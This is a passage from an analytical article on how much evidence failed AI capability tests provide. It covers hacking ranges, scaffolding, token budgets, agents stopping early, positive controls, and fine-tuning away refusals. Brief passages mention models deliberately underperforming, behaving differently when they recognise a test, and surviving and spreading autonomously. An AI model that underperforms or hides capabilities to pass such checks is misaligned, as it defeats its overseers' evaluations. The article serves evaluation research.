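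Kaur bases the amount of evidence required on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. A regulator who considers the unsafe release 100 times worse, and who starts from even odds, should approve the release only if the test divides the odds of the higher rate by at least 100. That takes 915 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, which is within reach of current practice, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts.

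She calculates that if evaluators can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a negative result can't halve the odds when the higher rate is below about 0.0014%. She doesn't claim that any particular danger is that rare, since nobody has measured the rates for chemical or biological weapons well enough to say. For a category that rare, she advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger test sets. A more sensitive scoring rule would also help, because counting partial progress towards a harmful answer makes the counted events more common.

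Kaur then compares a negative result with a single harmful output in the same n prompts. The likelihood ratio for one harmful output is:

(1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^(n − 1)

The factor 1/r reflects the one harmful output, which is twice as likely at the higher rate when r is one half. The rest of the expression reflects the other n − 1 prompts, which produced nothing harmful and so favour the lower rate. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 1.54. This is stronger evidence than the 0.77 from a negative result, but still weak, since it would raise the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 61%.

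The two results carry equal evidence when one multiplies the odds by the same factor by which the other divides them. This happens at a higher rate of approximately:

ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

For 520 prompts and a halved rate, the crossing rate is 0.133%. At that rate, a negative result divides the odds by about 1.4, and one harmful output multiplies them by the same factor. At higher rates, the negative result is the stronger evidence, so a single success does not always outweigh a run of failures. For 100 runs, the crossing rate is about 0.7%.

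When the higher rate is above 0.267%, twice the crossing rate, a single harmful output in 520 prompts favours the lower rate, because the higher one would probably have produced more. Kaur notes this reversal. It affects her most striking example, in which a negative result at a rate of 1% carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful output. At that rate both results favour the safer hypothesis, the negative one more strongly. The two results favour different hypotheses, with the negative one stronger, only when the higher rate is between 0.133% and 0.267%.

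### Comparing ability with inability

All of these comparisons assume that the model does the harmful thing at some nonzero rate, and they estimate that rate. An inability claim means that the rate is zero, so a single success would refute it.

The outside group recorded one success in 100 runs. That result is unsurprising whether the success rate is 1% or 2%, so it only slightly favours 1%, with a likelihood ratio of 0.73 for 2% against 1%. The comparison between 2% and zero is different. A model with a 2% success rate has a 27% chance of succeeding exactly once in 100 runs, while a model that can't complete the attack could produce this record only through an error, such as a faulty scoring program. If such an error had a 1% chance of occurring somewhere in the 100 runs, the likelihood ratio for 2% against zero would be 27. Kaur's figure for a reproduced success is 1 divided by the false-positive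 probability, which is the probability that testers would report a success although the model lacks the capability. If that probability is 1%, the figure is 100. Both figures depend far more on the chance of an error than on how many other runs failed.

She adds that a negative result gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 in this comparison "whatever n is". If she were right, the developer's 100 failures would say almost nothing about whether its model can complete the attack, and neither would 10,000. But her formula implies something different. If a model with the capability succeeds in a share q of runs, and a model without it never succeeds, the likelihood ratio after n failures is:

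(1 − q)^n

If a capable model succeeds in 5% of runs, the probability that it fails all of 100 runs is only 0.6%. Those failures would be strong evidence of inability, lowering the probability that the model is capable from 50% to 0.6%. For q = 1% the ratio is 0.37, and for q = 0.1% it is 0.9. Kaur says the ratio is close to 1 "whatever n is" because the events in question are rare. That is true for 100 runs at a rate of 0.1%, but for any fixed rate above zero the ratio shrinks towards zero as failures accumulate. At 0.1%, 3,000 failures reduce it to 0.05.

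She is right on one reading. Her hypothesis is that the model would fail under every possible way of eliciting the behaviour, but the test uses only one. If the testers' prompts and tools could never bring the capability out, q is zero for that test however capable the model is, and the developer would learn only about its own set-up, even from a million runs.

A capable model's success rate, q, varies with the task. For an easy task that it completes nine times out of ten, two failures give a ratio of 0.01. For a long attack in which even a capable model usually fails at some step, hundreds of failures may be weak evidence. Kaur thinks evaluators should measure q on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and says almost none report it.

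A model that is safe enough to release may also show the behaviour sometimes. The strength of the evidence from a failure then depends more on the gap between the rates for safe and unsafe models than on either rate alone. Kaur considers an attack procedure that gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the prompts on a fixed list got harmful output 0.1% of the time from unsafe models and 0.05% of the time from acceptable ones, it would take about 4,400 failures to lower the odds as much. But if the attack procedure also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, one failure divides the odds by only 1.5, and five failures together are weaker evidence than one failure of the more selective procedure. So if a red team reports only how often it breaks unsafe models, readers can't tell how much its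 failures lower the odds.

### What counts as one run

The formulas take n, the number of independent trials, as given. It is easy to put too large a number there.

Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her formulas in their own favour by counting an expert's individual prompts as separate trials. If a red-teamer sends a model 100 messages, changing each in response to the last answer, Kaur counts them as one trial, because the messages are neither independent nor alike. A second trial would have to start again with a different person or random seed and use nothing learned in the first.

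Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Counting each prompt once, Kaur calculates that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts would do so. But users are exposed to individual responses, and Anthropic had sampled five per prompt, 1,640 in total. Between 4 and 20 of those responses could have been harmful, and the card doesn't give the number. According to the card, one of the four prompts had disrupted the model in about half of its responses, so the responses to a prompt clearly weren't independent.

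*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes how to handle test questions that come in related groups, or clusters. If all the questions in a cluster always get the same score, the cluster counts as a single observation. If their scores are unrelated, each question counts separately. Most tests are somewhere in between. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses Hurlbert's term "sacrificial pseudoreplication" for the mistake of treating repeated measurements of one thing as separate cases.

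The standard correction comes from survey research, where people in the same village tend to give similar answers. It uses the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. When each cluster contains m runs, the effective sample size is:

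n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0, every run counts in full, and if ρ is 1, each cluster counts as one run. *Who Gets Named* (2026) measured how often language models name particular individuals in their answers, with an average of 20 runs per prompt. Within prompts, ρ was 0.258, which made 2,400 runs equivalent to only 407 independent ones.

The developer in the hypothetical case made all 100 runs against one simulated network. If the runs were otherwise independent, the upper limit of 2.95% applies to that network. The developer has a sample of only one for company networks in general. That network may have been unusually well defended, and another thousand runs against it wouldn't reveal that.

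Suppose the developer had instead made 20 runs against each of five networks. If every run against the same network had the same result, the 100 runs would amount to five trials, and the upper limit would be 45%. With the correlation of 0.258 from *Who Gets Named*, the effective sample size is 17, and the formula for n failures gives a limit of 16%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only a rough guide, because the correction was made for variances, not for the probability of seeing no successes. She prefers a beta-binomial model, which allows the success rate to differ between networks. With the same correlation, that model gives a limit of about 9%, still three times what the developer would get by treating the 100 runs as independent.

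Clustering affects attackers' attempts too. If 10,000 attempts target similar networks with similar prompts, they will tend to succeed or fail together. For a given average success rate p, the chance that every attempt fails is then higher than (1 − p)^10,000. The figure of 99% for one success in 100 runs therefore assumes independence both among the test runs and among the attacks.

### Attacks that take several steps

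An attack on a network may require getting into one machine, finding a password there, and using it to reach the next. Models rarely complete such tasks, so some evaluators test each step separately. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2024 for tasks that a model might need to perform to spread and sustain itself without human help. They divided each task into milestones and gave the model ten tries at each one, starting as though it had completed all the earlier ones. On one task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all 40 tries. The researchers estimated that a single attempt at the whole task had less than a 1 in 2,700 chance of success.

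That figure is for a single attempt. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, use the same 40 failures to calculate how many attempts an attacker could make before the risk of completing the task might exceed 1%. They count each try at a milestone as one attempt and work at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, the limit is 169 attempts, or 185 by a more precise computer-assisted proof. If the model keeps each milestone it has passed, the limit is only 10.

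A model that has to start over after a failure needs four successes in a row. The highest success rate consistent with the 40 failures is about 8.8% at each milestone, which makes the probability of four in a row roughly 1 in 16,600. It would take about 166 chances at such a streak for the risk to reach 1%. A model that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and at 8.8% each it has a better than 1% chance of getting them within 11 attempts.

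Real attacks can resemble either case. An intruder who trips an alarm may lose access to the whole network, whereas one who has installed a back door can return to the same machine the next day. A developer that has tested the steps separately needs to say which case it has assumed, because the same failures cover more than sixteen times as many attempts in one case as in the other.

The calculation also assumes that success at one step doesn't raise the chance of success at the next above the rate measured in tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues illustrate how this assumption can fail, using a task with two milestones. Suppose a model can handle one kind of network in ten, and reaches both milestones there and neither elsewhere. If each milestone were tested separately, with a new network every time, the model would reach it 10% of the time. Multiplying the two rates would give a 1% chance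 of reaching both, but the true figure is 10%.

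## Why tests miss capabilities a model has

The success rate in these calculations depends on the test set-up as well as the model. A model that completes the network attack half the time with good tools and plenty of computing power may never complete it with worse tools and less computing power. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what someone could get it to do. Attackers choose their own set-up, and they may have longer than the testers to improve it.

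### Too small a computing budget

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An agent working on a long task uses tokens to reason, issue commands and read the results. Evaluators usually cap the total to keep tests affordable and comparable. A run that reaches the cap counts as a failure, even if the agent was one step from finishing.

In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular reported results from running some of their private hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (single responses by the model). According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models could solve about 8% of AISI's tasks with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Until recently,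 extra budget had rarely changed results, because models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes. The newest models could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

A run with the larger budget cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the price would deter few criminals. AISI cautions that it made too few runs to measure success rates precisely and that it tested only hacking tasks.

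It also found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later study, links this steady rise to task length. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, it compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had needed. A task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. The relationship is loose, but it means a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these include the most realistic attacks.

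The token cap can therefore affect what an evaluator concludes. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that the best models could complete hacking tasks that take a human roughly 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to 14 hours. If a model's score is still rising when the evaluators stop, AISI treats the score as a lower bound.

Larger token budgets also improve performance in longer attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Taking over the company network in one range requires 32 steps, and attacking the industrial control system in the other requires 7. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no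 sign of levelling off, and an operator needs no particular technical skill to raise it. Newer models also got further on the same budget. At 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the company attack and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

None of the seven models completed the company attack, and the best single run got through 22 of the 32 steps. Extra computing power brought the models closer to completing it, but the results didn't refute a claim that they couldn't. AISI later found that no model could finish this range, called The Last Ones, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped its tests at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures, however many runs it made.

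More computing power doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the scores of every model AISI tried levelled off within its usual budget. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that ten leading models stopped improving in longer runs on a mixed set of tasks. Running several attempts in parallel also had limited benefit, because the models were poor at turning a good attempt into a final answer. This weakness matters less in hacking, where a captured flag or a crashed program shows which attempt worked. AISI likewise thinks extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work.

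Extending a single run brings smaller and smaller gains, even where performance keeps rising. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares four agent systems at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using Elo ratings, which score chess players by their wins and losses. Keeping the best of several independent attempts raises the rating by 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten attempts beats a single one with odds of ten to one. At small budgets, several of the systems gained more than that by building on their earlier work within a run, but at the largest budgets they all gained less. At those budgets, a tester or an attacker would probably do better to start several new runs than to prolong the old one, so a long run that has stalled doesn't show that the model has reached its limit.

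### Weak tools and scaffolding

In 2024, Google's Project Naptime used new scaffolding to raise GPT-4 Turbo's score at exploiting memory errors from 5% to 71%. The model is long out of date, but the example is still useful because the researchers explained what had been wrong with the first test. That test showed the model a program's whole source code and asked for an input that would exploit it (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). The model had to reply in a fixed format, without writing out its reasoning or running anything. Naptime let it look up parts of the code, use a debugger and run its own scripts, with up to 16 steps per attempt.

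Glazunov and Brand also repeated the original test without the new tools. GPT-4 Turbo scored 2% on one attempt and 20% on the best of twenty. All the solutions in these runs earned only partial credit, and the researchers expected the score to level off at around 50% with further attempts. With the new tools, the model reached 100% within ten attempts. More runs of the original test would have measured the model's performance in the weak set-up more precisely without showing what it could do with better tools.

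The wording of the prompt mattered too. The original prompt didn't mention that the task involved exploiting a memory error, and neither did the researchers' first version. When they added a sentence saying so, Google's small model Gemini 1.5 Flash improved from 26% to 72% on the best of twenty attempts. The tools alone barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 19% without them and 21% with them. Good scaffolding evidently doesn't make every model succeed, and a smaller model may struggle with a set-up that suits a larger one.

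Testers in 2026 still can't tell in advance which scaffolding will work. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) tested one model in five kinds of scaffolding on the same 33 hacking challenges.

| Scaffolding | Challenges solved, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 |
| Codex | 15 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 |
| GCAI, a minimal program written for the study | 10 |
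| CAI | 7 |
| All except Mistral Vibe, counted together | 17 |

Mistral Vibe also solved one challenge that the others missed, so the five scaffolds between them solved 18. The two highest-scoring scaffolds both ran out of time on two challenges that the minimal program solved in under four minutes each. A tester who used only one of those two scaffolds would have missed 3 of the 18 challenges the model could solve, and a tester who used only CAI would have missed 11.

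Some of these differences may be luck, because the scoreboard reflects a single run per challenge. CAI's low score also partly reflects its spending limit of $10 per run. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company whose model they tested, and they were arguing for combining scaffolds. Still, different scaffolds failed on different challenges, so a model that fails a challenge in the best overall scaffold might have solved it in a weaker one.

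### Agents that give up early

A large budget makes no difference if the agent stops before using it. Agents often end a run themselves by declaring the task finished or further progress impossible. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) measured how much capability this hides.

The researchers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on known, already repaired flaws in V8, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Each task has 16 levels, ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses, and an automatic grader checks which ones the agent has reached. They gave two openly available models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, up to 2,000 turns per run. In more than 90% of runs under the original rules, the agent stopped on its own before using up its budget.

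They then ran the same models under two other policies. In the simpler one, the agent got a standard message to keep working whenever it stopped, and the model summarised its work when the record grew too long. The other also restarted the agent from a summary when it kept stopping, and had it mark as unproven any claim that something was impossible. The scores below are the share of the 16 levels reached in at least one of three runs, averaged over 21 tasks.

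| Policy | DeepSeek | MiMo |
|---|---|---|
| Run ends when the agent stops | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| Agent told to continue | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| Agent told to continue, with restarts and relabelled claims | 51.8% | 67.0% |

Just over half of MiMo's total gain came from telling it to continue, and the rest required better handling of its record. The change at the highest level, running code of the model's choice, matters more for a claim that a model lacks a capability. Under the original rules, which let the agents decide when to stop, neither model did this on any of the 21 tasks, and an evaluator could have accurately reported that neither had ever succeeded. Under the most elaborate policy, DeepSeek succeeded on two tasks and MiMo on five.

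The agents were unreliable judges of what was possible. In 83% of DeepSeek's runs and 49% of MiMo's, the agent wrote in at least one summary that some level was impossible to reach. In the cases Kang and colleagues could compare, DeepSeek reached that level later in the same run 10.6% of the time, and MiMo 13.7%. In matching runs without such a statement, the models reached the level about twice as often. The agents may have made these statements in harder cases, or the statements may have discouraged them from trying. The study doesn't settle which. Either way, an agent's statement that a task is impossible is weak evidence that it can't do the task.

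The gains from persistence were limited. When told to continue, DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 levels between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. The researchers tested two models on flaws in one program and chose the 21 tasks because a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed them. On the other 20 tasks, DeepSeek gained only about half as much from continuing.

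### Proxy tasks that miss another route

A test can measure the wrong thing even with a generous budget, good tools and a persistent agent, because a model that fails the proxy task may be able to cause the same harm in another way.

Test designers can overlook an easy route even in programs they have built themselves. Glazunov and Brand found that some problems in the memory-error benchmark had a much easier solution than its designers had intended. Removing it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's best-of-twenty score on that part of the benchmark from 76% to 55%. This mistake made the model look better than it was, but if designers overlook an easy route in a real company's network, they may leave it out of their test, and a model that fails the test could still get into the real network.

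A long test can also hide skills that a model would need only near the end. If the model can't get past the third step of an attack, the test doesn't directly measure its ability to do the seventh. An attacker who already has access to the last part of the network, through a stolen password or an accomplice, may need help only with the seventh step.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe the effect of missing tests mathematically. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. Tests can detect only what the model can do, so the estimate ŷ never exceeds the true level y. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some lower level x is:

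P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−A)

Here A is the combined sensitivity of all the tests for levels between x and y. If A is 2, there is a 14% chance that all of those tests miss. If no tests cover that range, A is zero and the testers are certain to underestimate the model. Nobody knows the sensitivities well, and dangers may not fit on a single scale, so the formula is better for showing where an estimate goes wrong than for correcting it. Bova and colleagues also consider capabilities that make a system resistant to testing, which would include the ability to underperform deliberately.

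### A negative result that lasted a month

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But it could not complete the other range, Cooling Tower, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* identifies Cooling Tower as the seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The most recent models in the seven-model study had averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of those steps.

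AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the sections of the range that consist of ordinary computer systems. AISI also expected larger budgets to improve the model's results on the ranges, since performance was still rising at the cap of 100 million tokens. Two of the causes of an elicitation gap may therefore apply here: the test may not have reached the skill in question, and the budget may have been too small.

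In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later version with the same name) completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A conclusion from the April result that Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower would have been wrong about the newer version within about a month.

The newer version's success on Cooling Tower doesn't show that the April version could have completed it, because Anthropic had changed the model in between. AISI treats the result as an example of how much later versions can differ from earlier ones. The newer version also did better on The Last Ones, which is consistent with real improvement but isn't strong evidence by itself. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better by chance nearly one time in five.

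We also don't know whether the April version lacked the ability. AISI's April report doesn't give the number of attempts at Cooling Tower. If there were ten, as on The Last Ones, a version with a 30% success rate would have failed all of them only 3% of the time, so the April version was probably worse than the second. But a version with a 5% success rate would have failed all ten 60% of the time. The April version might also have succeeded with a larger budget, or handled the industrial part well if someone had got it past the rest.

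The later success rules out one explanation for the earlier failure, that Cooling Tower was broken or too hard for any current model. If AISI used the same tools and budget both times, its set-up in April was also good enough for a closely related model to succeed. The April failure is therefore somewhat better evidence that the first version was less capable, but it was useless as a guide to what the model would be able to do by May.

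### The limit set by a shared flaw

The causes of an elicitation gap all tend to affect every run in a test, because testers usually choose one budget, one scaffold and one set of tasks and then repeat the test. If the budget is too small for the attack, the hundredth run will fail for the same reason as the first. Calculations that treat the runs as independent leave this out.

A simple way to include this is to let e be the probability that the set-up can't reveal the capability even if the model has it. If the set-up is adequate, let a capable model succeed in a share q of independent runs. Then there are two ways for a capable model to fail all n runs:

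- The set-up is inadequate, with probability e, and every run is bound to fail.
- The set-up is adequate, with probability 1 − e, and the model happens to fail every time, with probability (1 − q)^n.

Adding the two gives the probability that a capable model fails all n runs:

e + (1 − e)(1 − q)^n

A model without the capability always fails, so this expression is also the likelihood ratio for capability after n failures. As n grows, (1 − q)^n shrinks towards zero, but the ratio never falls below e. If e is 0.2, no number of failures can cut the odds that the model is capable more than fivefold.

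The table shows the probability that a model has the capability after a series of failed runs, for someone who started at 50% and thinks a capable model would succeed in 5% of runs in an adequate set-up.

| Chance e that the set-up is inadequate | After 20 failures | After 100 failures | After 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 27% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 28% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
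| 20% | 33% | 17.0% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 40% | 33.5% | 33.3% |

The quality of the set-up makes only a modest difference after 20 failures, because chance could still explain the record, but after 100 it is the main factor. The developer in the hypothetical case might have calculated that its 100 failures left a 0.6% probability that the model can complete the attack. If there is a one in five chance that its set-up was inadequate, that probability is 17%, and another 900 failed runs would lower it by only about a third of a percentage point. Halving the chance of an inadequate set-up to 10% would lower it to 9.5% without any extra runs.

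The formula also shows how the developer's 100 failures and the outside group's success can both be genuine. If the success is real, the model is capable, so the failures need another explanation. With e at 20% and q at 5%, the probability that the developer's set-up was inadequate rises to 98%.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar limit in other kinds of repeated evidence. In one example, witnesses try to pick a criminal out of a police line-up. Witnesses in a fair line-up pick a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a badly run line-up, they pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If 1% of line-ups are badly run and the suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise that chance to 95%. Beyond a certain point, extra witnesses even lower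 it, because complete agreement is more typical of a bad line-up. In the model above, the evidence from failed tests also levels off, but it doesn't reverse, because an AI without the capability fails every run whether the set-up is good or bad.

Treating every set-up as either adequate or useless is a simplification. Gunn and colleagues point out that if a flawed test distinguishes the two hypotheses even slightly, enough results will eventually tell them apart. Suppose that a capable model succeeds once in 10,000 runs in the developer's poor set-up. Further failures would still be weak evidence against the capability, but it would take about 30,000 of them to reduce the likelihood ratio from 0.2 to 0.01.

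Nobody can work out e from the failures alone, because an inadequate set-up and an incapable model produce the same results, but past tests give a rough idea of its size. In the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the two best scaffolds each missed three of the 18 challenges that at least one scaffold solved, or one in six. So 20% is a believable figure for a tester who relies on one scaffold, though some of the misses were probably bad luck in a single run. The figure should be lower for a team that has tried many set-ups, and it could be much higher for a long attack tested on a small budget.

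Even a much smaller e matters when the acceptable risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

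If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues don't think one in a thousand is pessimistic. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

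In their safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues allowed a yearly probability of one in ten million for an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Suppose an inability argument has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. It can meet that limit only if, when the model does have the capability, the yearly probability of such an event is at most one in ten thousand. A model's failures on tests can't establish that the probability is that low, because it depends on who would use the model and what would stop them.

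Ord and colleagues add that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that the whole case rests on a flaw. If two groups test a model in different set-ups, each with an independent 20% chance of being inadequate, the chance that both are inadequate is only 4%. Failing in both could then cut the odds that the model has the capability by as much as a factor of 25. But if both groups stop their agents after 10 million tokens and the attack requires 30 million, both set-ups have the same flaw, and the second group's results add almost no evidence to the first group's.

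## How testers can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, and that more tests of the present kind won't change this. Clymer and colleagues disagree. They give inability arguments their top rating for strength, which they reserve for arguments that could reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level on their own.

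The two positions are closer than they seem. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model if they were better than every attacker at finding its dangerous capabilities. Attackers can use only the capabilities they find, so testers don't have to find the model's true limit. Clymer and colleagues similarly require a red team that is "sufficiently competitive" with attackers, and a model so far from being dangerous that missing a few techniques wouldn't change the conclusion.

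Researchers still disagree about whether anyone meets these conditions. Clymer and colleagues thought the models of early 2024 seemed "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe. Barnett and Thiergart thought the tests of the time were extremely likely to be missing important capabilities or threats. They were even more pessimistic about models that act on their own.

Researchers and officials met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They also thought that established methods can't give high-confidence estimates of the worst a model could do. They listed some ways to reduce how much tests underestimate a model's capabilities, such as testing versions that don't refuse, giving the model tools, and making small changes to its weights.

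An upper bound is always conditional. It takes the form "nobody with these resources could get more than this out of the model", so testers have to defend their assumption about resources as well as measure the score. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers publish such assumptions and have outside experts review them, and that development should stop if the experts find the justification inadequate.

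### Checking that the test can detect the capability

A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also tests a sample known to contain it. If the test misses the virus in that sample, the technicians don't trust the other results. AI testers can use the same kind of check, called a positive control, by testing a model known to have the capability. That model's success rate is an estimate of q, the rate at which a capable model would succeed on the test.

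Claude Mythos Preview could serve as a control for The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts. Suppose a new model has a 50% probability of being capable, and it then fails ten times in the same set-up. If capable models succeed 30% of the time, those failures would lower the probability to about 3%. But ten attempts are too few to measure the control's success rate well. The true rate could be as low as 8.7% (at 95% confidence), and a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row 40% of the time, so the probability would fall only to 29%. If the control had succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, the lower limit on its success rate would be about 22%, and the same ten failures would lower the probability to about 7%. Testers who can do more runs may therefore learn more by using some of them on the control.

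A successful control also rules out some faults in the set-up. If a capable model completes the attack, the simulated network must be working, the scoring program can detect a success, and the budget is large enough for at least one model. In the hypothetical case, if a control lowered the chance of an inadequate set-up from 20% to 5%, the probability that a model is capable despite 100 failures would fall from 17% to about 5%.

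However, the control can't rule out faults that affect only the new model. Scaffolding that suits the control may suit the new model poorly, as Project Naptime's tools did GPT-3.5 Turbo. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it's being tested. If the control performs to its full ability and the new model doesn't, the control's success rate overstates how well the test can detect the capability in the new model.

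For claims about a rate, Kaur also wants to know how often the test gets a harmful result from a model that is safe enough. She considers this harder to measure than the rate for a capable model. Testers who know only an upper bound on the safe model's rate can use that bound in the calculation. This makes their negative result look weaker than it is, which errs on the safe side.

Sometimes testers have no model to use as a control, because none has yet shown the capability. A human expert can at least show that the task is possible. But testers can't infer from the expert's success how often a capable model would succeed with their scaffolding and budget.

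### Easier tasks and safety margins

Failing an easy task is better evidence of inability than failing a hard one, because a capable model would rarely fail the easy task. But success at the easy task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one, which Barnett and Thiergart state as a requirement for proxy tasks.

Clymer and colleagues consider the threat of an AI system that survives and spreads on the internet by earning money. Their proxy task is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A model that can't open an account there might earn money elsewhere, so passing the task isn't strictly necessary for the threat. Typing valid commands into a computer is closer to necessary for a network attack, but capable models can already do it. The most clearly necessary tasks tend to be ones that models passed long ago.

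Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to justify a proxy task for human attackers if they understand the possible routes of attack as well as the attackers do. They don't see how to justify one for an AI system acting on its own, because it might succeed in a way that no human would and that doesn't require the skill that the task tests.

Testers can also arrange tasks by difficulty and find the hardest one a model completes. The distance between that task and the dangerous one is the safety margin. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task and with tasks that test its components. They use OpenAI's early model GPT-2 to explain why the margin has to be large. GPT-2 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it's hard to rule out that better scaffolding will later make even a weak model dangerous.

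Even a twentyfold margin may not be large enough. Suppose that an attack takes a skilled person 40 hours, and that a model can reliably complete hacking tasks that take a person 2 hours. A larger token budget alone raised AISI's estimate of this task length for the best models sevenfold. A similar increase here would cut the margin from a factor of 20 to less than a factor of three, before any improvement in tools or prompts.

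Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that capabilities grow smoothly enough for a margin to give warning. A model that narrowly fails every component of a task might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt and then succeed at all of them. The dangerous capability might also appear at the same time as the simpler ones testers were watching for. Results from AISI's Cooling Tower range give some support to this worry. Within a few months, the best models went from averaging little more than one of its seven steps to completing all of them.

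A margin measured on one model doesn't protect against its successor, which needs its own tests. It can protect against better scaffolding for the same model if the developer keeps watch and can withdraw the model in time. This requires secure weights, as Clymer and colleagues point out, because the developer can't withdraw a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Training the model towards the dangerous task

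An attacker who has a model's weights can train it further, so a developer who plans to publish the weights has reason to try this first. OpenAI did so before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger of the two to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, the two fields where it considered the risk most pressing (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

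The researchers considered an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it did no worse on tests of general ability.

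They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges with a command line and a browser. The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It scored slightly higher than OpenAI's earlier model o3 on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

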